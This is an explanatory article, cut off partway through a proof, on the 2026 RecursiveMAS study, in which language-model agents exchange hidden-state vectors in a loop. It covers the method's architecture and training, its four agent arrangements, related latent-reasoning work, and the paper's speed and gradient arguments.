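# Recursive Multi-Agent Systems, the April 2026 study of AI agents that re-examine their reasoning in latent space

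## What the study is, who wrote it and the ideas behind it

RecursiveMAS is a method in which several language models work together on a problem by exchanging lists of numbers instead of written messages. In *Recursive Multi-Agent Systems*, Zou, Pan and colleagues (2026) arrange the models in a loop and give each one a role, such as planning a solution or criticising it. The first model starts on the question, each model passes the numbers it computes to the next, and the last passes its numbers back to the first. After a fixed number of rounds, the last model writes an answer, which is the first text any of the models produces.

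The paper went online on 28 April 2026. Zou and colleagues report that RecursiveMAS was on average 8.3% more accurate, in relative terms rather than percentage points, than the strongest competing method across benchmarks (standard sets of test problems) in mathematics, science, medicine, search and programming. They also report that it ran 1.2 to 2.4 times as fast as the same loop of models communicating in written text, and produced 34.6% to 75.6% fewer tokens (the words and pieces of words that a language model reads and writes). The models were small by current standards, with roughly 1 to 9 billion parameters (the numbers a model learns in training). Zou and colleagues left those parameters unchanged and trained only the small networks that connect one model to the next, which they call RecursiveLinks.

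### Authorship and the Cornell label

*Recursive Multi-Agent Systems* lists authors from Stanford University, the University of Illinois Urbana-Champaign, the chip maker NVIDIA and MIT. Some descriptions call it a Cornell study, but no author gives a Cornell affiliation. Press coverage such as VentureBeat's *How RecursiveMAS speeds up multi-agent inference by 2.4x and reduces token usage* credited Illinois and Stanford.

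The Cornell label probably comes from the web page where people found the paper. Zou and colleagues posted it on arXiv, a server for preprints, which are papers made public before peer review. Cornell had hosted arXiv since 2001, according to NISO (2026), a standards body for libraries and publishers, and in the spring of 2026 the page for each paper still carried the university's name and logo, regardless of who wrote the paper. The page for *Improving the Efficiency of Language Agent Teams with Adaptive Task Graphs* (Mieczkowski, Ku and colleagues, 2026), an unrelated paper, has the same Cornell header. arXiv left Cornell and became an independent nonprofit on 1 July 2026, so the logo was on the RecursiveMAS page for its first two months, when the paper probably got most of its attention. This explanation is inferred from dates and page headers, but it accounts for the label without assuming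 that Cornell contributed to the study, which the author list does not support.

The author list differs between the project page and the revised paper. On the project page for *Recursive Multi-Agent Systems*, Yang, Zou and colleagues (2026) give a citation with twelve names, starting with Xiyuan Yang and Jiaru Zou, and list Illinois before Stanford. The version that Zou and colleagues posted on 13 July 2026 omits Yang, lists Jiaru Zou first with the note "Project Lead", and puts Stanford first among the affiliations. Neither gives a reason. The other eleven names are in the same order, and citations to "Yang et al." and "Zou et al." refer to the same study.

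The phrase "micro-reflections", also used to describe the study, is most likely someone's paraphrase. It does not appear in the paper's account of its method and experiments or on the project page. Zou and colleagues call the vectors "latent thoughts" and the trips around the loop "recursion rounds", though they do write that the loop lets each agent "reflect" on earlier outputs, and they call one of the agent roles a "Reflector".

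### Tokens, hidden states and agents

A language model might be asked how much change is due when someone buys six tickets at 7 euros each with a 50-euro note. It receives the question as a row of tokens and looks up an embedding for each one, a list of numbers that serves as the token's input form. The embeddings then pass through a stack of layers, each of which recomputes the numbers at every position using the positions before it. The last layer's output at a given position is called the hidden state, and is typically a list of one thousand to several thousand numbers. The model converts the hidden state at the final position into a probability for every token in its vocabulary, picks one, adds it to the row and starts again. Latent space is the space in which these internal vectors lie, as opposed to the text that a user sees.

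A model that answers "8" straight away has to multiply and subtract in one pass through its layers. With a chain of thought, it writes the intermediate reasoning first: "6 × 7 = 42, and 50 − 42 = 8." Each token it writes becomes input for the next pass, so it can write 42 first and subtract it later. Ge and Liao (2026), in *Can a Neural Network Think Before It Speaks?*, recall that around 2022, prompting models to think step by step raised accuracy on math problems from around 20% to over 80%.

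Writing out a token loses information, though. Suppose that after "6 × 7 =" the model gives "42" a probability of 90% and spreads the remaining 10% over 48, 36 and a few others. It writes "42", and the token doesn't record the doubt. Within a single model the loss is only partial, because the layers can still use the internal vectors they computed at earlier positions. But when one model passes text to another, the loss is complete, because the second model receives only the words. The argument for passing hidden states is therefore stronger for a team of models than for a single model, which is some reason to take the idea behind RecursiveMAS seriously even if latent reasoning in single models has a mixed record.

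There is also an argument for using tokens instead of vectors. If the hidden state is slightly off but the model still picks the right token, such as "42", the error disappears, whereas a vector passed on directly keeps its errors. Anyone can also read "42" and check it.

To keep its reasoning in latent space, a model skips the choice of a token. It takes the hidden state it has just computed and uses that as its next input:

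$$h_{t+1} = f_\theta([E_{\le t};\, h_t])$$

Here $f_\theta$ is the model with learned parameters $\theta$, $E_{\le t}$ is the sequence of input embeddings up to position $t$, and $h_t$ is the hidden state at that position, which is added to the end of the sequence in place of a written token's embedding. Zou and colleagues call the resulting vector $h_{t+1}$ a latent thought, where "thought" means only that the vector takes the place of a written step. On the ticket problem, a model might take twelve latent steps and then write "8", but none of the twelve vectors need represent 42.

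In this study, an agent is a language model that receives a question along with written instructions describing its role. Elsewhere the word usually implies that the model can also act, for instance by running programs, but only some of the agents here do that. A multi-agent system consists of several agents working on the same task. If a planner, a critic and a solver work on the ticket problem by exchanging text, the planner might write "multiply 6 by 7, then subtract from 50", the critic "correct, but report the change and not the price", and the solver "8 euros". The solver's answer can then go back to the planner for another round. After three rounds the agents have written nine passages, although the user needs only the final answer.

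With the same agents and the same number of rounds, RecursiveMAS replaces eight of those nine passages with latent thoughts. Each agent still receives its instructions and the question as text, but the handover between agents changes. A RecursiveLink translates the planner's vectors into a form the critic can use, and the translated vectors go directly into the critic's input.

### Where the parts come from

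Recursive Multi-Agent Systems combines three ideas that researchers had already tried in the year and a half before April 2026: using hidden states as thoughts, running a model's layers in loops and having agents exchange internal vectors.

Feeding hidden states back into a language model became a recognised technique with Coconut, which Hao and colleagues introduced in 2024. The primer *Recursive Transformers* describes Coconut as returning continuous hidden states to the model as reasoning states, where an ordinary model would decode each step into words. Quanta Magazine (2025) reported that on a test with many options to choose from, Coconut reached 97% accuracy against 77.5% for its competitor, with about a third as many tokens. On elementary math it again used about a third of the tokens but got only 34% right, against 43%. Hao attributed the good result to a model's ability to stay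 uncertain in latent space and commit only at the end. He suspected that Coconut did worse on math because it started as a standard pretrained model, and that it would have done better if its training had included latent reasoning from the beginning.

Coconut did badly on problems like the ticket problem, so feeding hidden states back does not by itself make a model better at arithmetic. RecursiveMAS adds a trained link that adjusts each hidden state before it re-enters the model, because the last layer's outputs differ statistically from the inputs the first layer normally receives. It also passes the vectors from one model to another, which Coconut never did. Zou and colleagues are, however, betting against Hao's suspicion about what held Coconut back. They use off-the-shelf models trained to produce text, keep them frozen, and rely on the links to compensate. If Hao is right, that design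 limits how well the agents can use latent thoughts. But if a small adapter is enough, it saves the great expense of training a model for latent reasoning from scratch.

A separate line of work leaves the input alone and repeats the layers. An ordinary model with 24 layers can apply 24 stages of processing to the ticket problem before it has to commit to its next token. Send the result through the same stack three more times and the count rises to 96, with no additional parameters. Zou and colleagues write the idea as

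$$H^{(0)} = E, \qquad H^{(r)} = f_\theta(H^{(r-1)}), \qquad r = 1, \dots, n,$$

where $E$ holds the embeddings of the input, $H^{(r)}$ the hidden states after pass $r$, and $f_\theta$ is the same stack of layers every time. The model uses only the final $H^{(n)}$ to predict a token.

Several groups published versions of this idea in 2025. Geiping and colleagues built a language model with recurrent depth, which can repeat a block of layers before it produces output. Zhu and colleagues pretrained a family of looped language models called LoopLM. The software company Apolo compares LoopLM's process to numerical methods that approach a solution by repeatedly refining an estimate. Jolicoeur-Martineau applied repeated refinement to tiny networks that learn particular reasoning tasks from worked examples and are not general language models.

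RecursiveMAS takes its name and its central analogy from this work. Zou and colleagues treat each agent as if it were one layer of a looped model, so that one trip around all the agents corresponds to one pass through the stack. The analogy is useful, but layers in a looped model are trained together, work with vectors of the same length and, in LoopLM's case, are trained from the start to have their output fed back in. The agents in RecursiveMAS come from the Qwen, Llama, Gemma and Mistral families, which different companies trained on different data. Their hidden states may differ in length and in what a given direction represents, so a Llama critic can't use a Gemma planner's vector without translation. Each "layer" is also a whole language model that runs many times per round, once for every latent thought it generates. The success of looped models therefore lends RecursiveMAS only some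 plausibility, and it takes experiments to show whether looping helps when the parts were trained separately.

The most closely related work is LatentMAS. *Latent Collaboration in Multi-Agent Systems* (Zou, Yang and colleagues, 2025) presented it as a way for agents to collaborate purely in latent space, without any training. Each agent generates latent thoughts from its last-layer hidden states, and the agents share these internal representations instead of text. Six of the eleven people on the revised RecursiveMAS paper (Jiaru Zou, Ruizhong Qiu, Pan Lu, Hanghang Tong, Jingrui He and James Zou) also worked on LatentMAS, as did Xiyuan Yang.

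RecursiveMAS adds training and a return path to the untrained exchange of vectors between agents in LatentMAS. Its links learn from examples with known answers and can join models of different sizes and makes. The last agent's vectors go back to the first for another round. Zou and colleagues describe the result as the first attempt to extend recursion from a single model to a whole system of agents. That seems fair if it means recursion in latent space with training through the entire loop, since agents that revise one another's written drafts over several rounds are an older idea. It is harder to say how much the training helps, because the paper's main comparison omits LatentMAS and so doesn't test the trained links against its untrained exchange.

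### Other meanings of "recursive"

The word has at least two other uses in current AI research, and RecursiveMAS is easy to confuse with both.

In 2025 Zhang and colleagues gave the name Recursive Language Models to a technique for handling very long texts. The software around the model stores the text outside the model, as *Recursive Transformers* explains. The model inspects the text through a program and calls models, including itself, on the relevant parts. Given a thousand-page contract, it might search for the termination clauses, send each one to a new call and combine the replies. The recursion is in these nested calls on smaller pieces. RecursiveMAS starts every round from the whole question and the previous round's vectors, rather than splitting up the problem. The introduction to *Recursive Multi-Agent Systems* can confuse readers because it uses "recursive language models" for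 models that reuse their layers and cites Zhang and colleagues among the examples. Its survey of related work mentions self-calling schemes for long texts separately.

Recursive self-improvement is a more consequential idea, in which an AI system makes itself or its successor more capable and the improved system then carries out the next improvement. Tang (2026), in *Recursive Self-Improvement through Multi-Agent Self-Supervision*, describes a method that uses several agents, as RecursiveMAS does, but is recursive in this sense. A single model proposes ways of organising a team of agents, runs them, judges the results and then trains on the records of its own work. The retrained model is better at designing and judging teams in the next cycle. After two cycles with a 27-billion-parameter model, Tang found 1.2 to 1.6 times higher performance per output token on four open-ended benchmarks.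 Chengshuai Yang (2026), not to be confused with Xiyuan Yang of RecursiveMAS, uses the word in the same sense in *How to Realize Recursively Self-Improving Agents and Personal Singularity*.

RecursiveMAS does nothing of the kind, although Zou and colleagues write of agents that "co-evolve". They define "recursive multi-agent evolution" as the progressive refinement of the agents' hidden states over the rounds, and those hidden states are vectors that the system computes for one question. The links do improve during training, but people run that training beforehand, on problems whose correct answers they supply, and the parameters stay fixed afterwards. After three rounds on the ticket problem, the system starts the next question with the same abilities it had before.

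## How the agents exchange and revisit reasoning without writing it

### Why a hidden state makes a poor input

An embedding represents a token already in the text, whereas the last layer computes a hidden state to predict the next token. In ordinary training, the first layer receives only embeddings, so it doesn't learn to process hidden states.

Part of the mismatch is in the length of the vectors. In most current models, each layer adds its result to a running vector, which gets longer as it passes through the layers. In *Fill the GAP*, Miao, Sun and colleagues (2026) measured this in Monet-7B, a model that reasons about images by feeding its hidden states back in. Even after the final normalisation step, the hidden states were about 290 times as long as the embeddings at text positions and 4.7 times as long at image positions. When they shrank the reused vectors to the length of the image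 embeddings, with no further training, accuracy rose from 61.3% to 63.3% on MathVista, a benchmark of math problems with pictures, and from 70.75% to 71.63% on a test with high-resolution images. These gains are small, so length is probably only part of the problem.

Coconut doesn't do this rescaling. *Training Large Language Models to Reason in a Continuous Latent Space* (2024), which introduced Coconut, notes that the final normalisation keeps these vectors from getting too large. The measurements on Monet-7B suggest this doesn't hold for every model, but Coconut also trains the model itself, so the model can adapt to the unusual inputs.

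In LatentMAS, Zou and colleagues multiply each hidden state by a fixed matrix. *SkillMem* (2026), a study that uses LatentMAS, gives the matrix as

$$W_a \approx W_{\text{out}}^{\dagger} W_{\text{in}}$$

Here $W_{\text{in}}$ holds the input embedding of every token, $W_{\text{out}}$ holds the vectors the model uses to score each token as output, and $\dagger$ marks the pseudoinverse, a stand-in for the inverse when a matrix has none. The product is the linear map that comes closest, over the whole vocabulary, to turning each token's output vector into its input embedding. It needs no training, but it does not depend on the hidden states a model produces, and the analysis in *SkillMem* allows for a remaining mismatch. Many small models, including Llama3.2-1B, use the same table of vectors for input and output, so the formula gives the identity matrix, which leaves hidden states unchanged.

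### The inner and outer links

RecursiveMAS uses a small trained network where LatentMAS has a fixed matrix. Within a single agent, the inner RecursiveLink turns a hidden state into the next input:

$$\mathcal{R}_{\text{in}}(h) = h + W_2\,\sigma(W_1 h)$$

The vector $h$ is the hidden state from the agent's last layer. $W_1$ and $W_2$ are matrices learned in training, and $\sigma$ is the GELU function, which leaves large positive numbers almost unchanged and pushes large negative ones to nearly zero. Without $\sigma$, the two matrices would be equivalent to a single matrix. The link adds the second term, $W_2\,\sigma(W_1 h)$, to $h$ as a correction. Zou and colleagues reason that $h$ already carries the meaning, so the network only has to learn how hidden states differ from embeddings. Their comparison of several link designs supports adding a correction to $h$.

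A toy example shows the arithmetic. Suppose hidden states had only two numbers, with $h = (2, 1)$, and training had produced the following weights (all of these numbers are invented):

$$W_1 = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & -1 \\ -1 & 1 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad W_2 = \begin{pmatrix} -1 & 0 \\ 0 & 1 \end{pmatrix}$$

Multiplying $h$ by $W_1$ gives $(1, -1)$. GELU turns 1 into about 0.84 and −1 into about −0.16. $W_2$ then flips the sign of the first number, so the correction is $(-0.84, -0.16)$, and adding it to $h$ gives $(1.16, 0.84)$. The link has shortened the vector and turned it slightly.

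Between two agents, an outer RecursiveLink with weights of its own does the translating:

$$\mathcal{R}_{\text{out}}(h) = W_3 h + W_2\,\sigma(W_1 h)$$

The extra matrix $W_3$ is needed because models can differ in width, the number of entries in their vectors. In the larger of the two planner-critic-solver systems, the planner, Gemma3-4B, has hidden states with 2,560 entries, while the critic, Llama3.2-3B, takes inputs with 3,072. Giving $W_2$ 3,072 rows makes the correction term the right length, but $h$ still has 2,560 entries and cannot be added to it. $W_3$, with 3,072 rows and 2,560 columns, first converts $h$ to the right length. It also helps between different models of equal width, because their vectors still need translating.

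The code that Zou and colleagues released applies layer normalisation, which puts vectors on a common scale, before and after each link. The published equations omit this step, though it may matter a good deal given the factor of 290 in Monet-7B.

Zou and colleagues report on their project page that they trained about 13 million parameters, or 0.31% of the full system. That figure seems to cover only one agent. The exact number in the paper, 13.12 million, is 0.31% of 4.2 billion, the size of one model rather than three. A single inner link needs two square matrices of width 2,560, which also hold 13.1 million numbers. The planner-critic-solver system has three inner and three outer links, so the total is probably several times higher, though still small compared with the roughly 11 billion parameters of the larger system's three models.

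### Three rounds on one question

In the first round of the ticket problem, the planner receives the question as text, along with a prompt that assigns it the role of planner and asks for "a step-by-step plan". It then takes a fixed number $m$ of latent steps. At each step, the inner link converts the new hidden state before it goes back into the planner. This produces $m$ latent thoughts and no written plan.

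The latent thoughts then go to the critic. Seddik and Fard (2026), in *Principled Thoughts for Latent Recursive LLM Systems*, a later study built on RecursiveMAS, write the transfer as

$$T = \mathcal{R}_{\text{out}}(\mathcal{R}_{\text{in}}(H))$$

where $H$ is the planner's sequence of hidden states and $T$ is the block of vectors that reaches the critic. Every vector passes through the planner's inner link and then through the outer link from planner to critic. The critic's prompt has a gap after the words "Here is the latent information from previous agent", and the vectors fill it, just where a written plan would otherwise go. The rest of the prompt asks the critic to criticise the initial plan and give a better one, and repeats the question.

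The critic then takes $m$ latent steps and passes its vectors to the solver, which is prompted for a solution with the final answer in a box. In the first round the solver writes no solution either. It takes $m$ latent steps, and another outer link carries the result back to the planner, whose prompt has a space for latent information from the previous round. RecursiveMAS's *Sequential-Light-Outerlinks*, the download page for the smaller system, lists three outer links: planner to critic, critic to solver, and solver to planner. The system uses the same links in every round.

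Each agent receives vectors only from the agent just before it. The solver never gets the planner's vectors directly, and in the second round the critic doesn't get back what it produced in the first. Everything the second round inherits from the first must therefore fit into the solver's $m$ vectors. The agents receive the question again each time, so they can in principle start afresh if those vectors don't help.

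In theory, $m$ vectors can hold far more information than $m$ tokens. *A Survey on Latent Reasoning* (2025) estimates that a token carries about 15 bits, while a hidden state of 2,560 numbers at 16 bits each can store up to 40,960 bits. The next agent may not be able to use all of that information, particularly if it is a frozen model trained on text.

The agents take nine turns over three rounds and write text only in the last turn. In the paper's tests, accuracy stopped rising at roughly $m = 80$ latent steps per turn. At that length, the other eight turns take 8 × 80 = 640 latent steps. With the released code's default of 32 steps per turn, they would take 256.

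In the ninth turn, the solver receives the critic's vectors from the third round and starts to write text, usually a complete worked solution. In the published output for one competition problem about rotating points in a plane, the solver sets up coordinates, applies a rotation matrix, derives a cosine of 29/36 and adds 29 and 36 to get the answer, 65. Zou and colleagues allowed up to 16,000 tokens for problems of this kind. The solver thus still writes an ordinary chain of thought after the 640 latent steps.

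### Training the links

With the language models frozen, the links train in two stages. In the first, each agent's inner link learns separately to turn hidden states into something close to embeddings. Its loss, the quantity that training tries to reduce, is

$$\text{inner loss} = 1 - \cos(a, b)$$

where $a$ stands for the vectors that come out of the inner link, and $b$ for the embeddings, in the agent's own model, of a text that the agent ought to produce, such as a plan. The cosine is 1 when two vectors point the same way and 0 when they are at right angles. Suppose the target embedding in the invented example were $(0.1, 0.1)$. The raw hidden state $(2, 1)$ would have a loss of 0.051, and the link's output $(1.16, 0.84)$ a loss of 0.012. That output is still ten times as long as the target, but the cosine ignores length. The loss can't teach a link to correct the size of its vectors,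 which is another reason to think that the normalisation in the code matters.

This stage pulls latent thoughts towards the embeddings of actual words, which should make them safer inputs for a frozen model. It probably also limits how far they can depart from what the agent would have written, and so reduces the freedom to stay uncertain that Hao saw as Coconut's strength.

Seddik and Fard describe a gap between how the links are trained and how they are used. In training, the agent receives the target text along with its prompt, and the links work on the hidden states at the positions of that text. When the system answers a new question, there is no target text, so the agent has to build each latent thought on the previous one. An error in the first latent step can then affect the 79 that follow, and the links haven't learned to handle such errors because they were trained only on hidden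 states from well-formed text.

The second stage connects the agents and trains the outer links together. The system runs through all its rounds on a question with a known answer, and the loss, called cross-entropy, depends only on the end result:

$$\text{outer loss} = -\sum_{t} \ln p_n(y_t)$$

Here $y_t$ is the $t$-th token of the correct answer, and $p_n(y_t)$ is the probability the solver assigns to it after all $n$ rounds, given the answer's earlier tokens. A token assigned a probability of 50% has a loss of 0.69, and one assigned 90% has a loss of 0.11.

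Backpropagation then calculates how a small change in each link would have altered that loss. It works backward from the answer through the solver, the link that fed it, the critic and so on to the first round. The error signal passes through the frozen models without changing them. Each outer link is used in several rounds, so its adjustment combines the signals from all of them. Zou and colleagues offer a theorem that the error signal would fade if it had to pass through written tokens.

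The outer links are trained only on the answer, so training doesn't directly reward a good plan or critique. If the critic's vectors made the correct answer more probable by restating the question in a convenient form, the loss would reward that as much as a real criticism of the plan. Only the first stage ties an agent's vectors to its role, through the choice of target text.

### Where the plans and critiques came from

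Zou and colleagues took the training problems from four existing collections: s1K for mathematics, m1k for medicine and science, OpenCodeReasoning for programming and ARPO-SFT for tool use. These problems had answers but no plans or critiques, so for the planner-critic-solver systems they had a much larger model, Qwen3.5-397B-A17B, rewrite each answer as an initial step-by-step plan and then as a refined plan that takes criticism into account. The initial plan became the planner's target text and the refined plan became the critic's, while the solver kept the original answer.

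So the critic is trained to produce an improved plan and doesn't have to list faults. The initial and improved plans both derive from a reference answer. If the larger model performed well, most of the initial plans were already sound, and the critic mostly learned to refine them. It would have had little practice correcting a plan that led to a wrong answer, which is when a critic is most useful.

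The paper's results come from more than one set of links. The project's code page, RecursiveMAS (2026), has included the full training code and data since 28 June 2026, and it lists separate mathematics and programming datasets for some of the arrangements. According to the page, the downloadable links do not replace the task-specific training behind the paper's results. Someone who wanted the published performance on both mathematics and programming would have to train the links for each.

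### Four ways to arrange the agents

Zou and colleagues built the system in four arrangements, one of them in two sizes.

| Arrangement | Agents and their models | Writes the answer |
|---|---|---|
| Sequential (light) | Planner: Qwen3-1.7B; critic: Llama3.2-1B; solver: Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | Solver |
| Sequential (scaled) | Planner: Gemma3-4B; critic: Llama3.2-3B; solver: Qwen3.5-4B | Solver |
| Mixture | Code: Qwen2.5-Coder-3B; science: BioMistral-7B; mathematics: DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B; summarizer: Qwen3.5-2B | Summarizer |
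| Distillation | Expert: Qwen3.5-9B; learner: Qwen3.5-4B | Learner |
| Deliberation | Reflector: Qwen3.5-4B; tool-caller: Qwen3.5-4B with tools | Tool-caller |

In the mixture arrangement, three specialists work on the same question in parallel and a summarizer combines their vectors. Links run both ways between each specialist and the summarizer, according to RecursiveMAS's *Mixture-Outerlinks*. The specialists have no direct links to one another, so the science model's reasoning about a question can reach the mathematics model only through the summarizer, a round later. Each specialist's training targets were its own answers to questions from its field, and the summarizer's were the reference answers.

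In this system's form of distillation, the 9-billion-parameter expert takes part in every question. Usually, the large model is no longer needed once a small one has been trained to imitate it. The expert sends guidance as latent thoughts to a learner less than half its size, which writes the answer. The expert trained on guidance texts it had written itself, and the learner trained on the reference answers.

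The deliberation arrangement pairs two copies of the same model, a reflector and a tool-caller, and only the tool-caller can search the web or run Python programs. RecursiveMAS's *Deliberation-Outerlinks* lists one link in each direction between them. Both agents were trained on the reference answers, so the reflector had no written reflections to learn from.

Search queries must be text, which limits what the reflector can examine. In one published example, the system is asked who was president of the United States in the year Citibank was founded. The first two rounds take place in latent space. In the last round, the system searches for the founding date, finds 1812, searches again and answers James Madison. Both searches come after the final exchange of latent thoughts, so no agent can reflect on the results. If the first search had returned the wrong year, only the tool-caller could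 have caught the error, through its own written reasoning.

### What happens on a second look

Zou and colleagues write that the loop lets agents "iteratively reflect on earlier system outputs". The only change for the planner in the second round is that the gap in its prompt now contains vectors from the solver. Its model, inner link, question and instructions stay the same. The planner is again told to produce a plan, with no instruction to look for mistakes in the solver's attempt. Only the critic and the reflector are told in their role prompts to do anything like a review.

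The number of rounds is fixed in advance, normally at the number used in training, so the ticket problem and a mathematics competition problem both get three. The agents stop when the rounds run out. The method doesn't test for agreement, although Zou and colleagues describe the deliberating agents as refining their solutions until they reach "a shared consensus". No separate module looks for errors, scores the latent thoughts or compares one round with the last. The system also doesn't keep earlier results to fall back on, so a third round can spoil a correct result from the second.

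*Can Test-Time Reconstruction Close the Loop on Latent Reasoning?* (2026) describes the general pattern as "open-loop latent conditioning", in which a later computation uses latent thoughts without checking their content. RecursiveMAS feeds its output back in a loop, but it is still open-loop in this sense, like a heater on a timer that runs repeatedly without measuring the temperature. Suppose the planner's vectors had misrepresented the 50-euro note as a 20-euro one. The critic would still have the correct figure in the text of the question, but no step compares that text with the vectors. The final answer could then look plausible even though part of the problem had been lost.

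In one of the paper's case studies, the problem is to find how many whole numbers $n$ greater than 1 make $2^{24}$ a perfect $n$th power. The correct answer is 7, because 24 has seven divisors greater than 1. With one round, RecursiveMAS answered 6, leaving out $n = 24$. With two or three rounds, it answered 7. Only the last round produces text, so the three answers must come from separate runs, and the agents in the two-round run had no written 6 to correct. The published outputs don't show whether the solver's vectors contained something equivalent in the first round. The text-based version of the system also answered 7.

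An agent can still correct a mistake. It receives the question as well as the plan, so if the question is clear, it may solve the problem itself even when the plan is poor. The second training stage also favors links that make the correct answer more probable after the full number of rounds, so the vectors may come to carry whatever helps the next agent improve on the last attempt. Such a tendency would be learned, and it may work on some questions and fail on others. The system cannot tell which kind it has.

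## Mathematical arguments for speed and trainability

Zou and colleagues give two mathematical reasons for passing vectors around the loop instead of text. Proposition 3.1 covers how much computation the system needs to answer a question, and Theorem 4.1 covers whether the error signal used in training vanishes as it passes back through several rounds.

### What each step costs

Proposition 3.1 considers $N$ agents. Each one reads a prompt of up to $t$ tokens and then takes $m$ steps, producing either $m$ written tokens or $m$ latent thoughts. The models have width $d$ and a vocabulary of $|V|$ tokens. The symbol $\Theta$ means that the cost grows in proportion to the expression in brackets, ignoring constant factors. For the loop that communicates in text, the cost is

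$$\Theta\big(N(m|V|d + (t+m)d^2 + (t+m)^2 d)\big)$$

and for RecursiveMAS it is

$$\Theta\big(N(md^2 + (t+m)d^2 + (t+m)^2 d)\big)$$

The two expressions differ only in their first terms. To write a token, a model compares its hidden state with a row of $d$ numbers for each token in the vocabulary, which takes $|V|d$ multiplications per step. An agent that produces a latent thought skips this and runs the hidden state through its link, whose matrices have about $d^2$ entries each. The term $(t+m)d^2$ covers the model's ordinary layers, which multiply the vector at every position by further matrices, and $(t+m)^2d$ covers attention, which compares each position with the earlier ones.

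This is the version in the paper's appendix and on Zou and colleagues' project page. The main text omits $(t+m)d^2$ from the formula for RecursiveMAS but includes it in the one for text. With a prompt of 200 tokens, 80 steps and a width of 2,560, the missing term is the largest of the three, at 1.8 billion, compared with 0.5 billion for the link and 0.2 billion for attention. The proof includes the term for both systems, so the omission is probably a mistake in restating the formula.

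The argument for a speed-up depends on $d$ being much smaller than $|V|$. For Qwen3.5-4B, the solver in the larger planner-critic-solver system, its developer Qwen lists a width ($d$) of 2,560 and a vocabulary ($|V|$) of 248,320, or $97d$. Scoring the vocabulary therefore takes $97d^2$ multiplications, while the two matrices of an inner link take $2d^2$.

How much time this saves depends on how much computation the rest of the step takes, which the $\Theta$ formulas don't show because they ignore constants. Qwen3.5-4B has 32 layers with several matrices in each, so its ordinary layers take far more than $d^2$ operations per position. Setting every constant to 1 therefore gives too high a speed-up, about 20 times for the 200-token prompt. Counting parameters gives a better estimate, since a step multiplies by nearly every parameter once. Zou and colleagues give 4.21 billion parameters for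 full fine-tuning of a single agent, or $642d^2$.

| Part of a step | Multiplications | Share of a text step |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary layers | $545d^2$ | 85% |
| Scoring the vocabulary | $97d^2$ | 15% |
| Inner link (latent steps only) | $2d^2$ | none |

A text step thus takes $642d^2$ operations and a latent step $547d^2$, which makes the latent step about 1.17 times as fast. This assumes the model uses the same table to read tokens and to score them. With separate tables the ratio would be 1.21, because looking up an input embedding takes no multiplication. Each latent thought must also pass through an outer link, which is wider in the code Zou and colleagues released than in the paper. The wider link adds about $5d^2$ operations, which barely changes the result.

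Attention adds the same amount of computation to both kinds of step, so it can only shrink the advantage. It matters less for this model than the formula suggests, because only 8 of the 32 layers use ordinary attention. The other 24 use Gated DeltaNet, whose computation grows in proportion to the length of the text rather than its square.

### Where the speed-up comes from

In the experiments, RecursiveMAS was on average 1.2 times as fast as the text loop with one round, 1.9 times with two and 2.4 times with three. Using less computation per step can't explain why the advantage grows, because the formulas don't include the number of rounds, and multiplying both by it wouldn't change their ratio.

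The number of steps explains the speed-up better. On MATH500, a benchmark of 500 mathematics problems, the larger text system produced an average of 4,100 tokens with three rounds, while RecursiveMAS produced 893. At 80 latent steps per turn, the turns before the written answer add 640 steps, which brings the RecursiveMAS total to 1,533. The text system therefore took 2.7 times as many steps, and RecursiveMAS was 2.6 times as fast. The same calculation gives step ratios of 1.5 for one round and 2.1 for two, close to the measured speed-ups of 1.4 and 2.0.

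This check is rough because it treats the three models as equally fast and the paper doesn't state how many latent steps each result used. It also works less well on AIME2025, a set of 30 competition problems, where the text loop took about 4 times as many steps but only 2.1 times as long. Even so, the MATH500 figures show that skipping the vocabulary calculation accounts for little of the work saved. Skipping it in 640 latent steps saves about as much work as 95 ordinary steps, while not writing out plans and critiques avoids about 2,570 steps.

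Proposition 3.1 leaves out this larger saving because it gives both systems the same $m$. It also leaves out the final answer, which RecursiveMAS has to write as text. In the MATH500 example, more than half of RecursiveMAS's steps produce written tokens and so require scoring the full vocabulary.

A latent step does take less computation, as the proposition states, but the difference is modest for models like these. By the same reasoning, a team of agents that kept each written plan or critique to 80 tokens would run almost as fast as RecursiveMAS. The speed argument for latent thoughts therefore depends on whether 80 vectors are more useful to the next agent than 80 tokens, which has to be tested by experiment.

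### Why text would block the error signal

Backpropagation multiplies the error signal by the derivative of each part of the system that the signal crosses. For a function that turns one vector into another, the derivative is a matrix, and its norm is the largest factor by which it can stretch a signal. If the norms are close to 0, the signal fades before it reaches the early rounds and the links there learn very little, a problem called a vanishing gradient.

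To compare text with a RecursiveLink, Zou and colleagues represent text by the function

$$\mathcal{R}_{\text{text}}(h) = W_{\text{in}}\,\text{softmax}(W_{\text{out}}h)$$

$W_{\text{out}}$ and $W_{\text{in}}$ are the scoring vectors and input embeddings from the LatentMAS formula, and softmax turns the scores into probabilities. The result is an average of all the embeddings, weighted by probability. Writing $p$ for the list of probabilities, the derivative is

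$$J_{\text{text}} = W_{\text{in}}\,S\,W_{\text{out}}, \qquad S = \text{diag}(p) - pp^T$$

where $\text{diag}(p)$ has the probabilities on its diagonal and zeros elsewhere, and $pp^T$ contains the product of every pair of probabilities. The proof then bounds the norm of $S$ in two steps:

$$\|S\| \;\le\; 1 - \sum_i p_i^2 \;\le\; -\sum_i p_i \ln p_i$$

The middle expression is the sum of the diagonal of $S$, which is at least as large as the norm because $S$ has no negative eigenvalues. The expression on the right is the entropy of the prediction, a measure of uncertainty that is 0 when one token has all the probability. The second inequality holds because $-\ln p_i$ is never smaller than $1 - p_i$. A confident prediction has low entropy, so $S$ is small.

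With a vocabulary of two tokens and probabilities of 0.99 and 0.01,

$$S = \begin{pmatrix} 0.0099 & -0.0099 \\ -0.0099 & 0.0099 \end{pmatrix}$$

The norm of $S$ is 0.0198, so $S$ lets through at most 2% of the signal. The norm is also below the entropy, which is 0.056. With probabilities of 0.5 and 0.5, all four entries have size 0.25, the norm is 0.5 and the entropy is 0.69. Three rounds with three agents involve eight handovers. If we count only this factor, the share of the signal that reaches the first agent is at most $0.0198^8$, or about two parts in a hundred trillion, in the confident case and at most $0.5^8$, or 0.4%, in the uncertain one.

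An even split between two tokens is the best case, since the norm of $S$ can never exceed 0.5. High entropy doesn't guarantee a strong signal. *ShortListing Model* (2025), a study of generating text and other discrete data, points out that the softmax derivative also vanishes when the probability is spread thinly over many options. For 1,000 equally likely tokens, the entropy is 6.9 but the norm of $S$ is only 0.001. Zou and colleagues could therefore have made a stronger claim.

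They also assume that $W_{\text{in}}$ and $W_{\text{out}}$ have norms bounded by a constant, and the size of that constant matters. With two tokens, the norm of the whole derivative is

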